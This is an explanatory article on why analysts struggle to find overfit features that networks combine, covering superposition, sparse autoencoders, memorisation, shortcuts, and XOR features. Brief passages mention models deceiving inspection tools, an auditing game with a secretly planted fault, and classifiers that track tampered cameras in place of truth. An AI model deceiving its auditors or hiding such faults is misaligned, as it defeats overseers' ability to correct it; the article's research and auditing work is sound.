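# Why human analysts struggle to find overfit features that a model combines in unexpected ways

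## What are derived features, and when is one overfit?

An overfit feature is a property that a neural network has learned to detect because of a pattern that helped on the training data but does not hold where the network will be used. Developers have good reason to look for such features before they release a model. They are hardest to find when several features each look harmless and the fault lies in how the network combines them.

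### Features, probes and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. If a layer has *m* activations, their values for any one input are a point in *m*-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in this space. The stronger the property, the further the activations move along that direction.

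A hypothetical email filter that sorts a company's mail into fraudulent and genuine might have one feature for "mentions an invoice" and another for "sent on a Monday". If each has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is not, the activations for an email are roughly the invoice direction times its value, plus the Monday direction times its value, plus whatever else the filter represents. This additive picture of how networks store concepts is a working assumption, and it has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also states that there is not yet a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

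An analyst who already suspects a feature can test for it with a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a property from the activations. For example, the analyst labels emails by whether they mention an invoice, records the activations for each, and fits a weighted sum that comes out positive for the emails that do. The weights give a candidate direction for the feature. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To test for use, the analyst has to intervene, for example by ablating the feature, which means switching it off and watching the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case where the two tests give different results. Single neurons detect French text in both small and large language models, but ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.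 Probes also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and this limit matters more for audits.

A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. The features could be "invoice", "Monday" and "has an attachment". To read a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend along its direction and treats any negative result as zero. For an email with only an invoice, it measures 1 for "invoice" and −½ for each of the others, which become zero, so the reading is exact. For an email with an invoice that arrives on a Monday, it reads ½ for each of those two features, when both should be 1. If all three features are present, the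 directions cancel and the email looks like one with none of them. Superposition therefore causes little error overall if features rarely occur together, but the readings are worst on the inputs that combine them.

### From activations to a dictionary

In a real network the directions are unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with two layers on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder takes the activations *h* and computes a strength *zᵢ* for every dictionary entry, setting negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction *dᵢ* by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to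 give a reconstruction *ĥ*. With directions of length one, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity, so it pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ideally, an invoice email sent on a Monday would activate an "invoice" entry, a "Monday" entry and almost nothing else. The analyst then reads the emails that activate an entry most strongly and works out what they have in common.

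The entries, known as SAE features, may or may not match units that the model uses. Developers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of entries is not a count of the model's features. The sparsity term can also produce entries that don't match the model's units. Suppose the invoice and Monday directions are at right angles. Describing an email that has both properties with two entries adds 2λ to the total, while a single entry pointing midway between them adds only about 1.4λ. Shi and colleagues describe this smaller penalty as one reason SAEs merge properties or use a narrow entry in place of a general one. An entry for "invoice on a Monday" is therefore weak evidence that the filter has such a feature.

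### Basic and derived features

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished basic features from derived ones in a 2024 exchange with Sam Marks, who had just found that language models represent many "exclusive or" (XOR) features, meaning "exactly one of A and B is true", with no obvious use. A basic feature is one that the network represents strongly and uses in its own right, while a derived feature is a function of other features. If "mentions an invoice" and "sent on a Monday" were basic features in the email filter, "mentions an invoice but was not sent on a Monday" would be derived, and so would the XOR of the two.

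Shah expected basic features to be more salient than derived ones, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. But Shah also allowed that some XORs are better thought of as basic, for instance when computing them is very useful to the model, so logical form alone does not determine whether a feature is basic. An analyst who reads the description "invoice, but not on a Monday" therefore cannot tell whether the filter relies heavily on this feature or barely represents it.

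A network can even act on a combination of features without having a separate direction for it. The filter could subtract the Monday value from the invoice value and flag any email that scores above one half. Only invoices sent on other days would score that high. An analyst who went through the earlier layer's features would find only "invoice" and "Monday".

### Three kinds of overfit feature

Suppose the filter uses "invoice, but not on a Monday" as a sign of fraud, and this helped on the training emails. Whether the feature is overfit depends on why it helped.

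The filter may have memorised an example. Suppose an employee once mistakenly marked a genuine invoice, sent on a Tuesday by a new supplier, as fraud. A large network can fit that one email without learning anything about the others. Under the standard definition, from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a learning method has memorised an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so had the example been left out of training. The memorisation score is the probability that the model predicts the label when trained with the example, minus the probability when trained without it. If 95 of 100 models trained with the email label it fraud, and only 10 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.85. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a cat labelled "chair".

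Memorising can sometimes help a model. Feldman argues that real data contain a long tail of rare cases, and that a model may have to memorise some of them to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found significant benefits from memorising on several standard benchmarks. For example, memorising an email from an unusual but real supplier will help if the supplier writes again. The feature built on the mislabelled invoice is overfit because memorising that invoice will not help with later emails.

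A coincidence of the sample is different because it involves many examples, all of them correct. For example, the training set might have only nine invoices from days other than Monday, eight of which happen to be fraudulent, even though the day makes no difference in the company's mail as a whole. The pattern would disappear in a larger sample from the same archive. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears when somebody collects new data.

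A shortcut still works on new data from the same source. If all of the company's regular suppliers send their bills on Mondays, an invoice on any other day really is more likely to be fraudulent, both in the training emails and in the rest of the archive. Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, which uses examples from the same source that were kept out of training. The feature would pass this test, but the filter would fail if the developer sold it to a firm whose suppliers bill on Thursdays.

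Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case of this kind. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and planted a shortcut in the data by always placing stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. The planted rule is a derived feature. Neither vertical nor horizontal position alone helps to identify a star, but the two together do, because a star is always at the top or on the left, but not both. Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for features that fail the held-out test, and treat shortcuts separately. Both fit the broader definition, since both rely on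 patterns that do not last.

The kinds can also occur together. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) deals with networks trained on data with a spurious correlation, a statistical link between some property and the right answer that has no bearing on the task. A small set of neurons was critical for memorising the minority of training examples that broke the link, and the networks did poorly on new examples of the same sort. In the email filter, that would mean using a Monday shortcut and memorising the few honest Tuesday invoices. The filter would then get every training email right, including the ones that might have exposed the shortcut.

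### Who decides that a feature is sound

Calling a feature overfit implies that some other feature would have been sound, but no calculation on the training data can distinguish the two. In the star and moon pictures, shape and location predict the label equally well, but people prefer shape because they know what stars and moons are. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it.

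Statisticians formally define a correlation as spurious if it is not causal, but this test is too strict for the purpose. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the moon, yet a model could predict one from the other quite well. When they reviewed 65 machine learning papers, they found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, that it would not carry over to new data, that a human would not use it, or that it could do harm.

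These grounds can conflict. If the email filter never leaves the company and the suppliers never change their billing day, the Monday rule will keep working, but one can still object that a weekday has nothing to do with fraud. What a human would do seems the weakest guide of the four. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a correct method that looked alien and that researchers understood only in retrospect. Whether a pattern will hold in use is at least a question of fact, but the answer depends on suppliers, customers and future mail, so an auditor needs to know about those as well as about the network.

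### The case for looking inside before release

An audit is a planned investigation of a trained model, done here before deployment, to find faults that ordinary tests miss. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, made an early argument for auditing models by inspecting their internals. Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote it down in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the text was Hubinger's own interpretation.

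Olah argued that inspection gives developers a "mulligan", golfers' slang for a shot that a player may take again. Before release, they examine what the model learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Olah added that this works only if the model is not actively deceiving the inspection tools. Ordinary overfit features, such as a Monday rule, meet that condition because they involve no deliberate deception. Ideally, developers would audit continuously as their systems grew more capable, rather than only just before release.

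Olah also wanted audits to catch problems reliably rather than by luck, and the team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, and another tries to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. In Hubinger's example, the altered network classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Dog and cat features are normal in an image classifier, so the fault is only in how this network responds when both are active.

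Olah was hopeful because he believed that people could understand a whole network with enough effort, even if they had to inspect every neuron. This is difficult partly because there are so many features. Because of superposition, a network may have many more features than neurons, and the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, for a single layer of one model, had 34 million entries. There are even more combinations of features to check. A reviewer could approve every feature of the email filter individually, since an invoice is reasonable evidence and a Monday is only a date. To find the fault, the reviewer has to look at the pair, and *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, in addition to triples.

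## Why does good performance on test data not rule out overfit features?

Developers usually start checking for overfitting with a held-out test rather than by searching through features or pairs of features. If the model does nearly as well on new examples as it did in training, they take this as a sign that it has not overfitted. This inference works for only some overfit features, partly because of how networks store what they have overfitted to. Researchers have studied this storage most closely for memorised examples.

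### Memorised examples in a very small network

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained tiny networks on limited data and examined what the networks stored. They were motivated partly by the fact that language models can reproduce passages word for word. A model could reserve a neuron for each passage, but this would be very wasteful. Superposition would need fewer neurons, and it should work well here because a model reproduces only one passage at a time, so the stored passages would not interfere with each other.

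Each input in the experiment was a list of 10,000 numbers, standing for 10,000 features. Any one number was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input had about ten active features. The researchers then scaled every input *x* to length one. The network had to compress *x* into two numbers and rebuild it from them:

*h* = *Wx*, *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

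Here *W* holds a two-dimensional direction for each of the 10,000 features, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared difference between *x* and *x′* over *T* training examples. Two numbers cannot represent all 10,000 features, so the network could keep only a little of the information in the data.

When the network was trained on few examples, it stored the examples themselves. The directions of the 10,000 features were scattered without clear order, but the compressed training examples each sat at their own corner of a regular polygon. Henighan and colleagues say such a network uses "datapoint features", each of which responds to a single training example. They contrast these with "generalizing features", which respond to a property that recurs in new inputs. An analyst who searched this network for meaningful properties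 of the input would find disordered directions, even though the network stored its examples neatly.

To follow the change from one kind to the other, the researchers defined the dimensionality of a training example *i*:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*hᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ (*ĥᵢ* · *hⱼ*)²

The vector *ĥᵢ* is *hᵢ* scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all training examples, including *i*. The denominator grows when other examples overlap with the direction of *i*. An example whose vector is orthogonal to all the others scores 1. If five examples sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, each scores 2/5, because they share two dimensions equally. In general, *T* examples evenly spaced around a circle score 2/*T* each. A similar formula gives the dimensionality of a feature.

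As the training set grew, the network passed through three regimes. With small sets, the examples scored 2/*T* and the features scored close to zero. With large sets, of about 5,000 examples or more, five features scored highly and formed a pentagon, while the network largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, the researchers found no clean structure of either sort. In this middle regime, adding training data first raised the error on new inputs and then lowered it, a pattern known as double descent.

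Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment in a comment published alongside Henighan and colleagues' results. The same three regimes appeared, but generalizing features took 20,000 examples to emerge instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. Jermyn then tested two explanations for the switch to generalizing features. The first was that the network runs out of room to store individual examples. If so, a stronger penalty on large weights should make the switch happen with fewer examples, but it did not. The second explanation, which fitted the results much better, was that a feature must occur several times, alongside different features, before the network can separate it from the rest. Across networks trained on rarer or more common features, generalizing features appeared once the training set contained each of them roughly 10 times. That takes about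 10,000 examples in the original set-up, where a feature is active in one example out of 1,000. The pattern was less clean in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

Jermyn also tried repeating a single example and found that two or three copies changed little. But when one example appeared 5 times in a set of 30,000, which is large enough for the network to learn generalizing features, the network stored that example alongside four such features and dropped a fifth. A network can therefore hold a memorized example among features that generalize. In this case, the swap would barely change the average error on new inputs, because each of the 10,000 features contributes so little to it.

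### What changes in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a similar switch in language models and estimated where it occurs. They measured memorisation in bits. If *θ* is a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data and *θ̂* is the trained model, the unintended memorisation of a text *x* is

*H*(*x* | *θ*) − *H*(*x* | *θ*, *θ̂*)

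where *H* is the length of the shortest description of *x* given those models. In other words, it is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what general knowledge would save. Random strings contain no general patterns, so the researchers used them to measure raw storage, and small GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns instead. Double descent began when the information in the training data exceeded the model's capacity. The figure of 3.6 is not a constant of nature, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small models, which had to memorise random labels.

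At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, so it can have memorised only a small part of it, most likely text that was repeated. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted up to 256 copies each of passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a text less when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depended on the text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Models also forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

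Repetition only partly explains memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also points to short word sequences that a passage shares with the rest of the data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared memorised sequences that appeared more than five times in training with those that appeared five times or fewer. Learning from other data kept weakening the model's memory of the frequent sequences, so it needed repeated exposure to retain them. On average, this learning had little effect on the rare ones. Much of this memorisation happened early, before or while the models acquired basic grammar, so a developer could not have avoided it just by ending training sooner.

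In the toy network, the datapoint feature is a separate unit for each example, but in a language model it can be spread across many neurons. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers planted in 5% of the training sums. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct answer even to the sums with wrong labels. Only later did they memorise the wrong answers. Even then, the correct first digit could still be read from the second-to-last layer about half the time, and the wrong one took over only in the final layer. The memorised answers came from many small shifts in the activation patterns of neurons that already took part in addition, rather than from a look-up table.

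In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". A model has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it could in principle recall a memorised wrong answer without that step. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, this impaired recall of the memorised answers too, though less than it impaired the correct ones. If larger models store errors in the same way, an auditor may find only sound features that are each slightly off, and none that corresponds to a memorised example.

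*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of this entanglement in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2. The paper ranks directions in the model's weights by how sharply the average error over many inputs rises when the weights move along them. A direction that serves only a few memorised texts has little effect on that average, so it ranks low. Removing the low-ranked directions from three layers cut exact recitation of one set of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning stayed within about 5% of its earlier level, but the model kept only 66–74% of its score on mathematics and 74–86% on recalling facts. Merullo and colleagues conclude that these abilities lie on a spectrum between memorisation and reasoning. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), in its review of earlier work,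 likewise describes the memorisation of whole paragraphs as spread across many triggers and entangled with general language ability.

### What a held-out test can catch

A held-out test estimates one quantity, the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. If *P* is the distribution of that source and ℓ measures the cost of a wrong prediction, the quantity is

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*

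A memorised example can affect this average if storing it distorts the model's answers to other inputs. Merullo and colleagues also trained image classifiers, including one with random labels on 10% of its training images. That classifier's accuracy on held-out images was 68.7%, compared with 77.2% for one trained on clean labels. A developer can also compare training and test scores. If a model fits every mislabelled training email but cannot predict the mistakes in new ones, it will score higher in training than on a test set with the same rate of mistakes.

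Du and colleagues' models are a useful exception. They had memorised nearly all the sums with wrong labels, yet their accuracy on held-out sums with correct labels was almost perfect. The test showed that the models could add, but it could not show that they would give a wrong answer whenever one of the memorised sums came up again.

A held-out test usually exposes coincidences that a model has learned, because they do not recur in a new sample. If the email filter treats invoices sent on days other than Monday as suspicious only because eight of the nine in its training set were fraudulent, it will flag honest invoices in fresh mail and its score will fall. But if those nine invoices came from 10,000 training emails, a test set of 1,000 would contain about one such invoice, and a single error could easily pass for noise. The test is sensitive to a faulty feature only in proportion to how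 often the feature affects the answer, and a feature that depends on several properties at once may affect it very rarely.

All of this assumes that the test examples are new. Wei and colleagues planted questions from standard benchmarks in their training data, and on three of the benchmarks even a single copy raised accuracy on the planted questions. Accuracy on the other questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve, and sometimes fell. A developer who unknowingly tested on the planted questions would have thought the model had become more skilled when it had only memorised them.

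Shortcuts are a different problem because they also improve performance on the test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in training images and would do so equally well in held-out images from the same clinics. The ink would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Collecting more test images from those clinics would only give a more precise estimate of the network's accuracy on lesions that doctors had already assessed, rather than on new patients. Language models learn shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports spurious links between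 the syntax of a text and its subject area, and recommends testing for them explicitly.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The ink improves the network's score, so training for accuracy pushes the network towards using it. D'Amour and colleagues pointed out that models can also pick up bad features when training doesn't push them that way. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. Some of those models may rely on sound features and others on shortcuts, and the procedure doesn't favor one over another. Which one the developer gets may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

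A standard model of infection is a simple example. Suppose *β* is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is how long they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everybody is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only this difference from the early case counts. For example, *β* = 0.3 per day with *D* = 10 days and *β* = 0.7 per day with *D* = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 5% with the second.

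D'Amour and colleagues found the same difficulty in medical genetics. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another in a prediction. The researchers grouped such variants into clusters and built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of representatives from each cluster. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as "non-British", and how a predictor ranked on the first group gave almost no guidance about how it would rank on the second. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

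For deep networks, the researchers trained the same model several times with ordinary procedures and no planted shortcuts, changing only a small detail such as the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy and then gave them stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. The copies' results on these tests differed, whereas a shortcut built into the data should have made them all fail in much the same way. The researchers found evidence of such differences in every area they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records.

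A stress test can expose a shortcut that a held-out test misses. To check the email filter for a Monday rule, a developer could change only the date on an invoice and see whether the filter classifies it differently. But the developer has to suspect the weekday first. Comparing retrained copies of the model takes less foresight, because disagreement on some unusual set of inputs is a warning even if nobody knows the cause. The developer still has to find such inputs, and the comparison won't help if every copy learns the same shortcut.

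### Telling apart classifiers that always agree

Sam Marks formalized the hardest version of this situation. Two classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are behaviourally identical on an ambiguous set of inputs *Dₐ*, meaning that *C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *Dₐ*, but only one of them reaches its answers in the intended way. They can disagree on the wider range of inputs *D* where the developer wants to use them. The task is to work out which is more accurate on *D* without any labelled example on which they disagree.

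Suppose that in all the mail a company has kept, every genuine invoice arrived on a Monday and every fraudulent one on another day. One filter checks the bank details and the other checks the date, and both get every invoice right. In the hard form of Marks's problem, the developer has only these invoices. No test on them can tell the filters apart, so the developer has to look at how the filters compute their answers. In the relaxed form, the developer also has invoices from a firm whose suppliers bill on Thursdays, but nobody has marked which are fraudulent. The developer can now see which invoices the filters disagree on, which is a strong hint that the date is involved. Labels for even a few of those invoices would show which filter is right. Both forms allow any amount of unrelated, unlabelled data, such as the text a language model was first trained on.

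Marks was mainly interested in advanced AI systems whose mistakes people cannot easily judge. In one example, the good classifier labels statements as true or false, and the bad one predicts whether intelligent people would believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check. In another example, the bad classifier reports whether a vault's contents look safe on camera, although someone may have tampered with the cameras. Marks expected the second case to be easier to solve by inspection, because the bad classifier has to represent something about cameras and the good one does not. Features for "true" and "true according to clever people" could be much harder to tell apart.

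Exact agreement between models is a pessimistic assumption, and Marks acknowledged that real models would rarely match on every input. In practice, the assumption represents the limits of what developers can learn from outputs. Marks preferred to work on the hard form of the problem because developers may not have many inputs from outside the ambiguous set. He proposed SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. For ordinary shortcuts, a developer who can get varied inputs should probably test the model on them first, since a single labelled input on which models disagree is more useful than a long inspection.

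### Which of two correlated features wins

If two features predict the training labels equally well, it would help to know in advance which one a model will use. In one series of experiments that measured this, a language model learned to sort passages into two categories with the uninformative names X and Y. The experimenter made language and the presence of code perfectly correlated by using only code with Spanish text and English prose as training passages. Either feature would therefore give the right answer every time, on the training passages and on any held-out passages of the same two types. When the experimenter then tried the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language.

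The experiments covered 37 features of text, including tone, formality, medical subject matter, lying and capital letters. They formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be correlated in two ways, which made 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In some runs the experimenter retrained the whole model on the categories (fine-tuning), and in others fitted only a linear probe to its activations. For features A and B, the margin of victory *M* was the average log-odds in favour of A on the two missing combinations. A log-odds of 5 means that the model favours one answer by about 150 to 1. A single number *s* for each feature, its strength, predicted the margins well:

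*M*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two ratings giving the expected result of a game. When the experimenter estimated the strengths without a given pair and then used them to predict that pair's winner, the prediction was correct in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

For probes, strength is close to salience, and some simple algebra explains why. Suppose that Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector *p* compared with English, and that code shifts them by *q* compared with prose. The two training categories then differ by *p* + *q*, and the probe's direction is roughly this difference. Spanish prose and English code differ by *p* − *q*, so the gap between their scores is

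(*p* − *q*) · (*p* + *q*) = ‖*p*‖² − ‖*q*‖²

If language moves the activations further than code does, the gap is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code, regardless of which feature the developer had in mind.

Fine-tuned models followed salience less closely. The rank correlation between a feature's strength in fine-tuning and its effect on the activations was 0.63 when the activations were averaged over the whole passage, and 0.85 just before the model answered. Small planted marks, such as a random string of characters, influenced fine-tuning much more than their effect on the average activations would suggest. An analyst who ranked features by salience could therefore put a decisive one far down the list.

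Spanish and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, 0 for o and so on) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model classified a calm passage by its tone even though every sentence in it was false. This suggests that a detector of dishonest text may learn the wrong feature if dishonesty coincides with a more conspicuous one in its training data. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely more on it, but had almost no effect on a probe.

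The evidence is limited because language models wrote most of the passages, the planted correlations were perfect, and AI systems did most of the coding. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. However, the ranking from probes carried over almost unchanged to four other models, and the ranking from fine-tuning carried over fairly well.

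A feature's strength also varied somewhat. The model learned mood when the confident training passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the experimenter reversed the pairing. If two features were nearly equal in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, much as D'Amour and colleagues would have predicted. The rankings from probes and fine-tuning agreed less well with six correlated features than with two.

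The experimenter also tried to break the correlation by adding a third combination to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. If that feature is code, the training data would have Spanish code in one category, and both English prose and Spanish prose in the other. This corrected the model's answers on the fourth combination, English code in this example, in 69% of the pairs, but it tended to fail when one feature was much stronger than the other. Even three of the four combinations do not determine the rule, because they fit both "contains code" and the derived feature "contains code and is in Spanish", which gives the wrong answer only for English code.

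## How do features combine, and how many combinations are there?

A rule such as "contains code and is in Spanish" is a conjunction, because it applies only when both features are present. Networks can also add up many weak cues or respond to an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. Someone who inspects features one at a time can miss a fault in any of these combinations, though for different reasons.

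### Many weak cues added together

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how language models answer arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers planted no overfit feature, so the results concern an ordinary skill. Most of the experiments used Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced a single neuron's activation with its activation from a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Very few neurons had much effect. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

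The researchers then plotted which arithmetic problems activated each neuron. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180. Others were active when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Many of the neurons slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted their pattern, while others passed information to later layers. No single pattern is enough to pick out 158, but 158 fits many of them and so gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They listed the types of pattern they could recognise, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type.

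Ablation supported this account. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fitted the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The model still answered most of them correctly, partly because other heuristics favoured the same answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers ablated neurons from all the types that applied to a given sum. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. An analyst who ablates features one at a time can therefore underestimate how much each one contributes.

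The model's mistakes are also hard to trace to a single feature. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might have too few heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but on average those sums had more relevant neurons than the sums it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. A reviewer who read a description of each neuron would find nothing wrong with "the first number is even", because the error is in the combined contribution. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of pattern themselves, so the tidy descriptions may partly reflect what people find easy to recognise.

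Addition has one advantage for an analyst, which is that each cue changes the score by the same amount regardless of which other cues are present, so a list of *n* weights describes the whole rule up to the final decision. But the decision depends on combinations. Suppose the email filter has ten cues worth 0.3 each and flags any email that scores above 1. It will flag any email with four or more of the cues, and there are 210 ways to choose four. The reviewer may find all ten weights reasonable and still not realise that the filter will flag a French email with an attachment that arrives from a new supplier on a Tuesday.

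### Why exclusive or needs another direction

In a conjunction, the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. At least in the simplest case, a linear probe can detect a conjunction without any extra work by the network. Let *a* and *b* each be 1 when the corresponding feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose the network stores them along separate directions. The probe can then add *a* and *b* and apply a threshold.

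| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 gives AND, and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. For XOR, the probe must accept a total of 1 and reject both 0 and 2, which no single threshold can do. Different weights don't help. If the weights are *p* and *q* and the threshold is *t*, the probe needs *p* > *t* and *q* > *t* to accept each feature alone, and *t* ≥ 0 to reject the case where both are absent. Then *p* + *q* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the probe also accepts the case where both are present.

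The network can solve this by computing a nonlinear function of the two features and storing it along a third direction. For example, *c* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when both features are present, and *a* + *b* − 2*c* equals their XOR. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two features. A linear probe can read at most 14 of them if the four combinations of *a* and *b* lie in a plane, but it can read all 16 if the combinations have suitable values in a third dimension.

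Even AND is readable only in a weak sense here. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish features whose present and absent cases can be separated by a plane from features that a probe can read with a clear margin, where values vary little within each group compared with the gap between the groups. The sum *a* + *b* is 2 when AND is true and either 0 or 1 when it is false, so the spread among the false cases is as large as the gap. If the features take intermediate values, a single threshold may not work. For instance, if *a* and *b* vary evenly between 0 and 1 and count as present above one half, the cases where both are present fill a square in one corner, and no straight line separates that square from the rest.

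### XORs with no apparent use

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that language models often represent the XOR of two features even without an obvious reason to use it. Rohin Shah had suggested this, and Sam Marks strongly disagreed and ran the experiments to prove him wrong. Marks had expected the XOR direction to appear only where it helps, because representing it uses some of the network's resources.

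The experiments used 3,000 true and false statements about where cities are, half of them containing "not", such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the other half. This gave three features: whether the statement began with "Alice:", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The activations came from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, at the full stop that ended each statement. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

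The probes were perfect or nearly perfect at reading XORs of these features, including "begins with Alice or contains 'not', but not both", which has no obvious use. Marks also split the statements into negated and non-negated groups and subtracted each group's average activations from those of every statement in it. Afterwards a probe could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still read the XORs that involved "not".

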